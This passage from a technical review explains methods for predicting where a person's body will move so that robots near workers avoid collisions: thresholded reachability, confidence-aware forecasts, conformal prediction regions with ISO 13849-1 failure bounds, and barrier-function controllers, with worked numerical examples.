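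For example, suppose two goals are 90 degrees apart as seen from the person, with a belief of 0.5 in each and a threshold of 0.1. Headings are continuous, so the probabilities are densities per radian. Heading straight for goal 2 has a density of 0.29, so it is allowed. After one observed step towards goal 1, the belief in goal 1 rises to 0.88 and the density of turning to goal 2 falls to 0.12, which is still allowed. After a second step towards goal 1, the density falls to 0.077, and the software excludes that heading. The robot can calculate how each possible step would change its belief before the person moves.

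To turn the allowed actions into a region, the method uses *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which treats the forecast as an optimal-control problem: which points could someone get to by choosing among the allowed actions as cleverly as possible? The software computes a function $V(\tau,z)$ that is zero or negative exactly where the person could be, with the matching belief, after a time $\tau$. It starts from a function $l(z)$ that is negative in a small region around the present state and positive elsewhere, and it solves

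$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau}+\max_{u\in\,\mathcal U(z)}\nabla V\cdot f(z,u)=0,\qquad V(0,z)=l(z)$$

The function $f(z,u)$ gives the rate at which position and belief change under action $u$, and $\nabla V$ points in the direction in which $V$ rises fastest. At each point, the equation lowers $V$ at the fastest rate at which any allowed action could carry the person outwards. If every heading is allowed and $l$ is roughly the distance from the person, $V$ falls by 0.6 metres per second, so a point 1.2 metres away joins the region after two seconds.

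That region is a circle with an area of about 4.5 square metres. If the model allowed only headings within 60 degrees of straight ahead, the region after two seconds would be a slice from the front of the circle, about a fifth of its area. The calculation also produces the future beliefs, which the robot discards before it checks its path.

### Tests with people who did not fit the model

Bajcsy compared the method with the full reachable set and with a Bayesian forecast, which uses the same model of intentions but keeps only the future positions that are probable enough. Bajcsy scored each forecast on accuracy and conservatism. Accuracy was the share of moments when the region contained the person's whole future path up to the forecast horizon. Conservatism was the region's size as a percentage of the full reachable set. The threshold was 0.02, and all the people were simulated.

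In one group of tests, the person walked to a goal in the model from seven starting points at each of five levels of randomness, which ranged from none to completely random headings. The thresholded region was about 45 per cent of the size of the full set and about twice the size of the Bayesian one, and it stayed accurate at every level. In two further groups, the person walked to one of seven goals missing from the model, or around one of seven obstacles that the robot didn't know about. The less likely the path was under the model, the more the Bayesian forecast's accuracy fell, while the thresholded forecast stayed more accurate.

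One trial used a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, and a real person tracked by motion capture. The robot's model included two possible goals for the person, who instead walked to a point midway between them. The Bayesian forecast predicted that the person would veer to one side, and the robot collided with them. With the full reachable set, the robot had to leave the test area to avoid the person. With the thresholded region, it changed course early and reached its goal without a collision. The trial demonstrated only one scenario, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

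The wrong goal in that trial was also an easy one for the method. If the two goals are 45 degrees to either side, the heading straight between them is the most probable under the averaged model, with a density of 0.31 against 0.29 for either goal. The Bayesian forecast fails only because it assumes the person will choose one goal and keep to it. A person who turns round and walks back is a harder case, because that heading has a density of about 0.006 and a threshold of 0.02 excludes it.

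### What the threshold leaves out

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of the same approach, gives two conditions under which the region is sure to contain the person. The person must take only actions that are likely enough under their real intention, and every action that is likely enough under that intention must also be likely enough under the robot's belief.

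Uncertainty about the goal alone can break the first condition. Suppose leaning across the bench has a probability of 0.06 if the worker wants the screws and zero if they want the drill. If the worker wants the screws but the robot gives each goal a probability of 0.5, the lean's average probability is 0.03. A threshold of 0.05 then removes the lean, although it would pass if the robot gave the screws a probability of 1. Halving the threshold would fix this case, but if the robot gave the real goal a probability of only 0.1, the threshold would have to be about a tenth as high.

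The method does not protect a worker who breaks the second condition by lunging. If SARA shield used a thresholded region, its braking manoeuvres would avoid only the places the kept actions lead to, and the worker's hand might already be in the robot arm's path when the cameras register the lunge.

The threshold also doesn't depend on how much harm an action could cause. In the earlier example of expected cost, a 1 per cent chance of a reach was enough to slow the arm down, but a threshold of 0.05 removes that reach before the planner can consider it. The designer could set a lower threshold for actions that bring the hand towards the arm, but that would require a judgement about injuries that the method doesn't provide.

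Somebody has to choose the number, and it is hard to say what it means. Bansal and colleagues warn that a threshold that is too high makes the region too optimistic, but they don't derive it from an acceptable risk. Three problems make such a derivation difficult:

- The threshold applies to each step, while the danger depends on the whole movement. If the worker has a 5 per cent chance of an excluded action at each of ten independent steps, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent. Some of those would still leave the hand inside the region.
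- The region can keep a rarer movement and drop a more common one. Three independent steps with a probability of 0.10 each have a joint probability of 0.001, and all three are allowed. The lunge is ten times as probable, and it is not.
- The result depends on how finely the designer divides the actions. If the model splits the reach for the screw box into ten slightly different reaches of 0.03 each, a threshold of 0.05 removes all ten.

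As a precaution, the planner could use the full reachable set for the 0.3 seconds the arm needs to stop, and the thresholded region only to plan further ahead. This would cover lunges at any speed up to the assumed maximum. The arm would still have to stop whenever a hand is very close, but the planner could choose paths that bring it close to a hand less often.

### Forecasts that widen when the model stops fitting

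Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, and Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, deal with a wrong model in another way. Their robot keeps the full set of probabilities but checks how well the model has recently explained the person, and it spreads the forecast out when the fit is poor. The probability of an action is

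$$P(u\mid x;\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

where $Q(x,u)$ measures how well the action serves the goal in the model. The number $\beta$ is the *model confidence*. When it is near zero, all actions are about equally probable, and when it is high, nearly all the probability goes to the best one. The robot holds a belief over a few values of $\beta$, five in the experiments, and updates it after each observed action. It also assumes a small chance at every step that $\beta$ has changed, so old observations gradually lose their influence.

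Suppose walking towards the goal has a $Q$ of 0, stepping sideways −1 and walking away −2, and the robot gives equal belief to $\beta=5$ and $\beta=0.2$. It forecasts these actions with probabilities of 70, 17 and 13 per cent. If the person steps sideways, which is very unlikely under $\beta=5$, the robot's belief in $\beta=0.2$ rises to 98 per cent. Its next forecast for the three actions, in the same order, is 41, 32 and 26 per cent.

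Bajcsy also describes trials in which a small drone flew near a walking person. In one, the person walked around a spill that the drone couldn't detect. A drone with its confidence fixed at a high value relied on its forecast and hit the person. A drone with its confidence fixed at a low value took large detours, and one that updated its confidence avoided a person who turned unexpectedly.

This kind of forecast widens only after something surprising has happened. That may be soon enough for a person on foot and a slow drone. At the bench, a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers about 20 centimetres in the time between two camera images plus the processing delay, before the arm even begins to brake. A thresholded region protects against any action the threshold keeps, even before the person begins it, but it doesn't grow when the model repeatedly mispredicts, unless those errors happen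 to shift the probabilities assigned to the person's goals. The two methods could be combined, which Bajcsy names as future work.

A robot's confidence can also take a long time to build up. Bansal and colleagues considered a robot that starts out 90 per cent sure a person is moving at random, when the person is in fact walking straight. They calculated that the robot would need to watch for 3.2 seconds to become 90 per cent sure of the opposite if the person's steps were the most informative, and 11.2 seconds if they were the least informative, whereas a reach across a bench takes about a second.

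### Faster forecasts for several people

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, made the confidence-based forecast much faster by moving 8,192 simulated copies of the person forward in parallel on a graphics processor, instead of calculating a probability for every place the person could be. A ten-step forecast takes 8 milliseconds. They report a 300-fold speed-up over an uncompiled program on an ordinary processor. The speed-up over a compiled one, which took 229 milliseconds, is about 29-fold.

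They tested it with a wheeled robot moving at up to 1.1 metres per second among as many as five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. With several people, the forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. The researchers solved this by giving almost no probability to fast movement by anyone the camera saw standing still. This is effectively a threshold, and it removes the movement that matters most for safety, a sudden start from rest. They attributed near-misses between the robot and people to tracking errors and a mismatch between the model and real behaviour. They suggest adding a reachability method to strengthen the guarantees.

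Their program also keeps the belief fixed during each forecast, a simplification found in earlier work too. Bajcsy's method avoids this by including the belief in the state, which is computationally demanding in a different way.

### From a walking person to a whole arm

All of the trials above involve people on foot, whom the models represent as points on the floor. Hamilton–Jacobi methods usually store $V$ on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the state. A walker with two possible goals needs three dimensions, two for position and one for the belief. With 50 grid points along each, the grid has 125,000 points. A wrist moving in space needs four dimensions and 6.25 million points. A model that describes an arm by seven joint angles and their speeds needs 15 dimensions and about $3\times10^{25}$ points, which no computer can store. Every extra goal adds another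 dimension. Bajcsy's method does cope well with long forecasts of people who may change their minds, because its computation grows only in proportion to the horizon. The Bayesian forecast has to follow every sequence of goals, and it became too slow beyond 1.8 seconds.

Predicting the wrist alone may be manageable, but a region for the wrist only loosely constrains the elbow, which can be in many places for the same wrist position. The designer could use a full reachable set for the elbow and a thresholded one for the wrist, but the elbow's set would then cover some of the space that thresholding had freed.

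Some recent work makes the calculation faster. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) solves the equation in advance, so that a robot moving indoors only has to look up values while it plans. It doesn't use forecasts of people, so it loses the information about intentions that made the region smaller. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, point out that a planner often needs to know only how far somebody can move towards the robot. From a range of possible models, their method finds one that reaches almost furthest in that direction and computes the region for that model alone. In simulations with small vehicles, this took 0.154 seconds for one direction, compared with 0.457 seconds for the whole range of models.

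That is still slow for a bench, where a hand moving at 1 metre per second would travel 15 centimetres during the calculation. The shortcut also errs on the unsafe side. In the reported directions, its result fell short of the full calculation by up to 4.8 per cent, or about 9 centimetres. The full calculation overestimates somewhat, so the true shortfall may be smaller, but a planner would still have to add the missing distance as a margin.

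Models of intention for arm movements are at an early stage. *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) predicts a reaching movement together with the action it belongs to, using data from a simulated torso and right arm with only two degrees of freedom. Most such models also leave out the person's reaction to the robot, which *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) argues they should include. A worker who sees the robot's arm coming may stop reaching for the screw box or hurry to get there first, and either reaction would change the probabilities to which the threshold applies.

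A simpler version of the idea already works with arms. Robotics 24/7's *MIT Motion-Planning Algorithm Enables Robot to Safely Dress a Person* describes a robot that helps someone dress using two models of the person, one moving up and one moving down. The planner looks for a movement that is safe under both, without deciding which is right. The two models require no threshold, but a person who jerks sideways fits neither.

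## Prediction regions that hold with a stated probability

With *conformal prediction*, an engineer chooses in advance how often the worker's hand may leave the predicted region. An engineer who draws the region by discarding unlikely actions doesn't know how often this will happen. In conformal prediction, the engineer chooses a miss rate, such as one in ten or one in 10,000, measures a forecaster's errors on held-out recordings, and makes the region just large enough to meet that rate. This requires no knowledge of how the forecaster works, and a bad forecaster only leads to larger regions.

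### A region from nineteen old errors

Suppose a network forecasts where the worker's hand will be in 0.4 seconds. The engineer sets aside 19 recorded movements that played no part in training, runs the network on each, and measures how far the hand ended up from the forecast. In order of size, the errors in millimetres are:

12, 15, 18, 21, 23, 26, 28, 31, 34, 37, 41, 45, 50, 56, 63, 72, 85, 110, 240

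These errors are the *scores*, and the 19 recordings are the *calibration set*. With $n$ scores and an accepted miss rate $\alpha$, the engineer takes the score in position

$$b=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a miss rate of 10 per cent, $b$ is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th score is 110. The region for any new forecast is then a sphere with a radius of 110 millimetres around the predicted position. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call this *split conformal prediction*, because one part of the data trains the network and another part calibrates the region.

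The rule follows from a counting argument. With the new movement's error added, the list has 20 entries. If the new movement is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it has a probability of 18/20, or 90 per cent, of being among the lowest 18. An error among the lowest 18 is at most 110 millimetres, which puts the hand inside the sphere. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, gives the general form, in which the probability is $b/(n+1)$ when the radius is the $b$-th smallest of $n$ old errors. The argument does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or the network to be accurate.

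Stricter targets need much more data. For 95 per cent, the engineer takes the 19th and largest score, 240 millimetres from one clumsy reach, which more than doubles the radius. For 99 per cent, the rule requires a 20th score, but there are only 19, so no finite sphere meets the target. Calibration takes at least 99 recordings at 99 per cent and 9,999 at 99.99 per cent. With exactly that many, the radius depends entirely on the worst error.

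The new case must resemble the old ones in a precise sense called *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the cases doesn't change how probable the list is. Someone who saw the 20 errors in shuffled order could therefore only guess which one was new. Independent recordings from one population are exchangeable, but Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the method needs only exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than independence. If the 19 recordings show an experienced worker and the new one shows a trainee who keeps dropping things, the new error is more likely to be among the largest, and the 90 per cent probability no longer holds.

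Even when the premise is true, the 90 per cent is an average over all movements. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call this *marginal coverage*. If 95 of 100 movements are screw-driving and five are grabs at a falling part, a region that contains the hand in 90 of the screw-driving movements and none of the grabs meets its target exactly. Average error can hide failures on rare movements in the same way.

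The figure also averages over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. A set of 19 independent recordings may by chance contain few large errors, which makes the sphere too small for all later use. For about one such set in twelve, the true coverage of the 90 per cent sphere is below 80 per cent. Using more recordings reduces this problem.

### Scaling the region to the forecast

A single radius is larger than needed while the worker drives a screw and may be too small during a reach. If the forecaster also returns a predicted spread, such as the standard deviation from likelihood training, the engineer can divide each error by the spread predicted for that case and use the result as the score. Angelopoulos and Bates write the region as the forecast plus or minus $\hat q\,\hat\sigma$, where $\hat q$ is the score that the rule selects and $\hat\sigma$ is the predicted spread. With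 a $\hat q$ of 2.5, a forecast with a spread of 2 centimetres gets a radius of 5 centimetres, and one with a spread of 8 centimetres gets a radius of 20.

Calibration corrects predicted spreads that are all wrong by the same factor. If the network gives half the proper spread in every case, every score doubles, so $\hat q$ doubles and the regions stay the same. But calibration can't correct spreads that are too small in only some cases. If the network predicts its smallest spreads just before a person lunges, the regions will be smallest then, and overall coverage can still be 90 per cent because the larger regions in other cases cover more than 90 per cent of them. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that coverage holds for any score, but that the usefulness of the regions depends mainly on choosing a good one.

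### From two cameras to a set of spheres

Thumm and colleagues applied this to the two-camera system described earlier, with a target of 99.99 per cent. In the first step, their version of the joint-finding network, YOLO26, returns each joint's position in each image and a *covariance matrix*, which describes an ellipse around the joint. The ellipse is long in the directions where the estimate is poor. Triangulation turns the two ellipses into an ellipsoid in space, which is large if, for example, the robot's arm half hides an elbow from one camera. The forecaster takes the poses and these ellipsoids and returns its forecasts in the same form.

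They first trained the positions alone, then the spreads with the rest of the network fixed, and finally everything together. The last stage gives more weight to joints with unusually uncertain input, because occlusions are rare but critical. This is similar to the reweighting in ManiCast, but uses uncertainty instead of cost. Another term in the loss, the *pinball loss*, penalises a radius that is too small 9,999 times as heavily, per millimetre, as one that is too large. The final stage made the average forecast worse, raising the error at 400 milliseconds from 62.4 millimetres to the 69.4 mentioned earlier.

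After training comes the calibration. For joint $j$ at forecast step $k$, the score is

$$A_k^j=\frac{\lVert p_k^j-\hat p_k^j\rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C_k^j)}}$$

where $p$ is the joint's actual position, $\hat p$ the forecast and $C$ the predicted covariance matrix. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the variance along the longest axis of the ellipsoid, so its square root is the predicted spread in the worst direction. A wrist that ends up 12 centimetres from its forecast, with a largest spread of 3 centimetres, has a score of 4.

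With 13 joints and ten steps, there are 130 lists of scores and 130 thresholds, one for each joint at each step. For a new forecast, the software multiplies each joint's largest spread by its threshold and uses the result as the radius of a sphere around the predicted position. A threshold of 9 and a spread of 3 centimetres would give a radius of 27 centimetres. Spheres take up more room than ellipsoids, but the software can check them for overlap much faster.

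SARA shield then uses these spheres instead of assuming that the person might move in any direction at the ISO speed limit. Forecast steps are 40 milliseconds apart, and between them each sphere grows at 2 metres per second, by up to 8 centimetres. For each body part, the software makes a capsule from the spheres at its two ends, using the larger radius. The check and its proof are otherwise unchanged, but instead of assuming that the person never exceeds a speed limit, the proof now assumes that they stay inside the capsules, which happens only with some probability.

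### What the system does with unfamiliar inputs

The calibration is valid only for inputs like those in the calibration set, but a neural network returns a pose and a spread for any picture. Thumm and colleagues therefore added two monitors for *out-of-distribution inputs*, one for the camera image and one for the 50-pose movement. Both use sketched Lanczos uncertainty, a method based on the network's gradients, which show how the output would change if the weights changed slightly. A large gradient in weight directions that the training data left undetermined suggests an unfamiliar input.

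They set the alarm levels so that about one familiar input in ten also triggers them. The software replaces a flagged pose with the pose it had forecast for that moment. The forecaster needs 50 poses in a row, so if the software discarded flagged poses, a false alarm rate of only 5 per cent would make 92.3 per cent of forecasts fail. If the movement monitor raises the alarm, the software rejects the new forecast and keeps using the old one, which has 40 milliseconds less left each time. It accepts a new forecast once the movement passes the monitor and the last three poses all came from images. Requiring three such poses instead of 50 reduced the share of unusable pose histories from 16.6 to 12.6 per cent, but increased the average error by 1.9 per cent.

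The old forecast may be a poor substitute when the worker moves suddenly. Suppose a worker who has been driving screws lunges for a falling part, and the movement monitor flags this as unfamiliar. The arm then keeps using a forecast made before the lunge, in which the worker is still driving screws. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate the regions for reused forecasts, but argue that a reused forecast is more likely than an unfamiliar input to resemble the calibration data. That may be true on average, but enlarging the region would be safer when the monitor flags a movement.

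The evidence for the monitors is also mixed. The image monitor was tested on telling normal images from pictures of tigers, and the movement monitor on spotting poses in scrambled order. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar input, the image monitor scored the unfamiliar one higher 99.8 per cent of the time, and the movement monitor did so 98.6 per cent of the time. But tigers and scrambled movements are easy cases. A joint left its sphere in 436 test forecasts, and filtering out flagged inputs removed only two of them. Flagging one test input in ten at random would have removed about 44. The failures therefore seem to have come from inputs that looked ordinary.

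### Dangerous failures per hour

A factory can't certify a robot with a miss rate for spheres, because the standard ISO 13849-1 rates safety systems by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, written PFH$_\text{D}$. The standard sorts systems into five *performance levels* from a to e. Level d, the usual target for robots that work with people, requires a value from $10^{-7}$ up to but not including $10^{-6}$. At that level, a company running 500 robots for 2,000 hours a year each, or a million hours in total, should expect less than one dangerous failure a year.

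To get from the spheres to this number, Thumm and colleagues define two events. A *prediction failure*, $F$, happens when at least one joint leaves its sphere at some forecast step. A *dangerous failure*, $D$, happens when the arm touches the person although the shield had approved the movement. If every joint stays inside its sphere, the person is inside the capsules. The shield approves only movements that avoid the capsules, so the arm can't touch the person. A dangerous failure can therefore happen only together with a prediction failure, and

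$$P(D)=P(F)\,P(D\mid F)$$

The shield runs every 4 milliseconds, which makes $N_h$ = 3,600 / 0.004 = 900,000 checks an hour. Adding up the probability over all of them gives

$$\text{PFH}_\text{D}=N_h\,P(F)\,P(D\mid F)$$

Adding the checks' failure probabilities can overstate the chance of at least one failure in an hour, but never understate it, whether or not the checks are independent.

The researchers estimated $P(F)$ by running the system on the test recordings and counting the forecasts with a prediction failure. Consecutive forecasts share 49 of their 50 input poses, so they aren't independent evidence. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how long failures persist and divided the number of forecasts accordingly.

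Counting contacts this rare on a real arm would take millions of hours of observation, so they estimated $P(D\mid F)$ by simulation. They took the failed forecasts, placed the recorded person at random positions and angles around the robot, started the arm at a random point in a recorded pick-and-place movement, and checked whether it hit the person. The arm hit the person in four of 265 billion placements.

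Both estimates could be too low by chance, so they used an upper confidence limit for each, chosen so that both limits hold together with 99.999 per cent confidence. For $P(F)$, the limit appears to be the 1.3 per cent in their results. Four contacts in 265 billion is a rate of $1.5\times10^{-11}$, and the upper limit works out at about $8.1\times10^{-11}$. Multiplying gives

$$900{,}000\times0.013\times8.1\times10^{-11}\approx9.5\times10^{-7}$$

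which is the published bound, and just inside level d.

With a 1.3 per cent failure rate, a joint would be outside its sphere in up to 11,700 checks an hour. The bound falls below one in a million only because the simulated arm almost never met the person during those failures. Larger spheres also help, since they keep the arm further away even when a joint is slightly outside. But the bound depends mostly on the simulated placements, for which conformal prediction offers no guarantee.

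### Smaller regions against fewer failures

| Region around each joint | Joint outside its sphere | Median volume (m³) | 95th percentile of volume (m³) | Simulated contacts | Bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 speed limit | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.686 | 3.244 | 0 | 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated for each joint and step | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.090 | 0.651 | 4 | 9.50 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated for the whole movement | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.413 | 6.352 | 0 | 1.91 × 10⁻⁸ |
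| Predicted spread without calibration | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 0.011 | 0.174 | 24,722 | 1.61 × 10⁻² |

*Results on Human3.6M, from Thumm and colleagues. The second row leaves out inputs that the monitors flagged.*

The calibrated spheres have a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from the ISO speed limit, which corresponds to a radius of about 28 centimetres instead of 55. Both methods allow for camera errors, because the speed-limit spheres also start from a calibrated sphere around the current pose. Such comparisons usually treat the hand position as known when computing the ISO spheres.

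The smaller regions are less safe by this measure, with a bound nearly six times higher than that of the speed limit. The true difference could be larger, because the speed-limit regions led to no contacts, so their bound depends on how many placements the researchers simulated. Both bounds are within level d. A designer who chooses the smaller spheres accepts more risk in exchange for more room, as with the other methods so far. The study compared volumes, not completed movements, so it is unclear how much more work the arm would get done.

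The last row gives the results without calibration. The researchers took the predicted covariance at face value and assumed that errors follow a bell curve, in which case a radius of about 4.6 spreads would contain the joint 99.99 per cent of the time. The joint was outside that radius 68 times as often as expected. The bound was 0.016 failures an hour, or one in about 62 hours, which is some 17,000 times the calibrated bound. Calibration lowered the bound by roughly doubling the typical radius.

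### Every joint or the whole movement

A target of 99.99 per cent for each joint at each step guarantees only 98.7 per cent for the movement as a whole. One forecast has 130 combinations of joint and step, and each may fail once in 10,000 cases. If the failures never coincided, 1.3 per cent of forecasts would have at least one joint outside its sphere. In practice failures cluster, because a wrist that is outside at 0.3 seconds is probably still outside at 0.32. Clustering reduces the share of forecasts that fail, but the per-joint calibration doesn't guarantee that reduction.

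Calibrating on the largest of the 130 scores in each recording solves this by giving a single threshold that covers all joints and steps together (third row of the table). The bound is 50 times lower than with the per-joint version, and the median region is still smaller than the ISO region. The method works less well when the forecast is uncertain. One region in twenty is larger than 6.35 cubic metres, the volume of a sphere with a radius of about 1.15 metres, which would stop most arms at a bench. The worst joint also sets the threshold for every other joint, so a hip that hardly moves gets the same multiplier as a wrist.

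### How far the calibration carries over

In the per-joint version, joints were outside their spheres 1.6 times in 10,000, above the target of one in 10,000. This could be chance, or it could come from a difference between people, because the calibration recordings are half of the data from one actor and the test recordings come from one other actor. At a target this strict, a few of the largest errors determine each threshold, and they may all come from a single sudden movement in the calibration data. One test person is too few to tell these explanations apart, and a new employee would differ from the calibration actor in ways that can't be predicted from these recordings.

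Theory allows for imperfect exchangeability, at a price. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that for dependent data, such as overlapping stretches of one recording, the coverage is still at least

$$1-\alpha-\varepsilon_{\text{cal}}-\delta_{\text{cal}}-\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$$

under certain assumptions, where the last three terms grow with the dependence in the calibration and test data. If they add up to one percentage point, a 90 per cent region becomes an 89 per cent region, and hardly anybody would mind. A 99.99 per cent region becomes a 98.99 per cent one, with about 100 times as many misses. Zhang and Carlone (2025), in *CUPS*, which estimates body shape and pose from video, also found that their data are not fully exchangeable, and derived two bounds on how much coverage this costs.

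The recordings also differ from a robot's workplace because the actors in Human3.6M had no robot beside them. Thumm and colleagues removed movements faster than 2 metres per second from the test data, so they computed the bound of $9.5\times10^{-7}$ without very fast movements such as a grab at a falling screwdriver. They report that the real arm, which used a single depth camera, stopped before the operator could reach it in every trial. This is encouraging, but the trials did not measure coverage with that camera.

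### Two minutes in the robot's path

In the simulated placements, a person is always within 10 metres of the robot and is in its path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. A worker at a shared bench could easily be in its path for longer. If the failure rate rises in proportion to this time, the bound passes the limit for level d at 2.4 minutes per hour, and at 23 minutes it is about ten times the limit. Thumm and colleagues write that the placements should match the workplace and that one can sample more of them close to the robot, so an engineer could redo the calculation for a particular bench. They would probably need larger regions or much more simulation to get an acceptable bound.

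Placing people at random also removes any link between where they are and how they move. In the simulation, a forecast that fails because somebody suddenly sits down is as likely to occur next to the arm as one that fails during a reach. At the bench, the worker and the arm both move towards the parts, so failures may be concentrated near the arm. If so, the real $P(D\mid F)$ would be higher than the simulated one. In another respect the simulation overstates the danger, because it counts every contact as a dangerous failure, including a light touch that would hurt nobody.

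A sufficiently low failure rate is only one requirement for level d. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable hardware architecture, fault detection, protection against faults that disable several parts at once, and measures against software errors. In a fault-tolerant design such as the standard's Category 3, a single fault must not remove the protection. The camera system has only one sensing channel, and if the camera kept sending the same image of a worker standing still, both monitors might well accept it. Thumm and colleagues describe their bound as necessary but not sufficient for level d.

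### Regions at 95 per cent

Most other work on calibrated human motion aims for 95 per cent. Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, add calibrated regions to a forecaster based on siMLPe and build the response to unfamiliar inputs into the spread. Their network computes a list of features $\phi$ from the observed movement, and they multiply the predicted variance by

$$\kappa=1+\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi$$

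where $\Lambda$ sums up the features of all the training movements. With a single feature and a $\Lambda$ of 100, a typical movement with $\phi=1$ gets a factor of 1.01. A movement with $\phi=10$, far outside the usual range, gets a factor of 2, which makes the spread 41 per cent larger. The arm would then keep further away from a worker who moves strangely, whereas the system with the two monitors would go on using an old forecast.

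On Human3.6M, the tenth of movements with the largest $\kappa$ had 1.79 times the average error, so the factor does identify difficult cases. Hossain and colleagues caution that it depends on the features the network has learned and isn't a general detector of unfamiliar inputs. Computing $\kappa$ takes only one pass through the network, so it is much faster than the two monitors.

They calibrated on 512 stretches of movement and tested on another 1,024, drawn at random from the same pool. A calibration stretch and a test stretch can therefore come from the same person performing the same action. This makes exchangeability nearly true by design, but the test gives little evidence of coverage for a person the system has never recorded. They write that with dependent or shifted data, users should treat the coverage as an empirical result and not a guarantee.

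The 95 per cent applies to each coordinate separately. In a one-second forecast with 1,650 numbers, about 82 would fall outside their intervals on average, and the three intervals for a wrist might all hold at once only 85 per cent of the time. Hossain and colleagues also offer a region for the entire movement. For a safety check, however, 95 per cent is far too low even when perfectly calibrated, and 512 recordings are too few to calibrate a region for a whole movement at 99.99 per cent.

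The space in which the engineer calibrates also matters. *Uncertainty-aware calibrated 3D human motion forecasting with latent conformal prediction* (Ma, Li and Liang, 2026) uses an invertible network to convert movements into abstract coordinates, called a *latent space*, where the distribution of possible futures is easier to describe, and calibrates there. Thumm and colleagues report that the resulting regions contained the true joint positions on Human3.6M only 79.3 per cent of the time, against a target of 95 per cent.

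An exactly invertible conversion shouldn't lose any coverage, because a movement is inside the latent region if and only if its converted version is inside the converted region. The loss therefore probably arises when the method replaces the complicated converted region with a simpler one for the joints. Whatever causes the loss, a robot's designer has to check the coverage in the room, where collisions happen.

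### Margins that widen with the predicted spread

Some controllers use a forecaster's uncertainty without calibrating it. Busellato and colleagues, whose hand forecaster appeared earlier, built one such controller on *control barrier functions*. A barrier function $h$ is zero or negative while the robot is in a safe state. At every step, the controller computes the command closest to what the task requires, subject to a limit on how fast $h$ may rise. The limit tightens as $h$ approaches zero, so the arm slows gradually near the boundary. With the setting in their experiments, an arm 8 millimetres from the boundary may approach it at up to 1 metre per second, and at 2 millimetres the limit is 25 centimetres per second.

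An ordinary barrier function considers only the hand's current position, so it acts late. A *predictive* one also checks the positions forecast for the next second. The version that Busellato and colleagues propose, the *uncertainty-aware predictive control barrier function*, adds a margin that depends on the forecast's spread $\sigma$:

$$h=d_{\min}+\min(\gamma\sigma,\;d_{\min})-d$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the hand and the arm, $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance allowed, and $\gamma$ a weight, for which 5 worked best. If $d_{\min}$ is 10 centimetres, a spread of 1 centimetre raises the required distance to 15 centimetres, and a spread of 2 centimetres raises it to 20. The cap keeps it at 20 for larger spreads, such as 15 centimetres. Busellato and colleagues added the cap in case the network overestimates its uncertainty. But the cap also stops the margin from growing when the hand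 is hardest to predict. This would happen often, since the average error at one second is 7.3 centimetres.

If no command satisfies all its constraints, the controller can also break one and incur a penalty, so that it always has a command to send. This gives up the mathematical guarantee that makes barrier functions attractive. The penalty for breaking the constraint on the forecast positions falls slightly as the forecast becomes less certain, from 100 to as little as 95.

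The new method did well in small tests. With a wooden hand that moved the same way each time, the arm came too close 43 times per run with the ordinary barrier function, 13.3 times with the predictive one and 0.2 times with the new method, averaged over five runs. With a real operator who copied those movements during a handover, the figures were 94.3, 34.3 and 2. These figures presumably count moments within a few approaches, since 94 separate approaches could hardly fit into a run of under six seconds. The new method was also no slower at the task.

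Only three runs per method involved the operator, who was the same person each time. The average of two violations per run has a standard deviation of 3.5, which would fit two runs with none and one with six. During violations, the arm was on average 1.2 centimetres too close. Busellato and colleagues list the single operator and the prescribed movements as limitations.

For predictions one second ahead, the 90 per cent intervals contained the hand 90.7 per cent of the time, the 95 per cent intervals 94.3, and the 99 per cent intervals 97.6. The bell curve fits ordinary movements well, but the hand falls outside the 99 per cent intervals 2.4 times as often as it should. Conformal calibration on held-out recordings would correct the intervals for people and movements like those in the recordings. The controller would still need to drop the cap and the permission to break constraints before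 its margins held with a stated probability.

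## How small errors in the observed movement can ruin a forecast

All of these methods start from observed poses, which are never exact. Errors of a few millimetres usually do little harm. But a forecaster extrapolates from small differences between successive poses, so a few millimetres in the wrong places can double or triple the error of its forecast. This gives another meaning of worst case. Among all inputs that differ from the observed movement by at most a small amount, it is the one that makes the forecast most wrong. If $X$ is the observed movement, $Y$ what the person does next, $f$ the forecaster and $L$ the forecast error, the worst case is

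$$W(X)=\max_{\lVert X'-X\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;L\bigl(f(X'),Y\bigr)$$

The condition under the maximum means that no coordinate of any joint, in any of the observed poses, may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Researchers call a harmful change within this limit an *adversarial perturbation* and the search for it an *attack*, even if nobody intends any harm.

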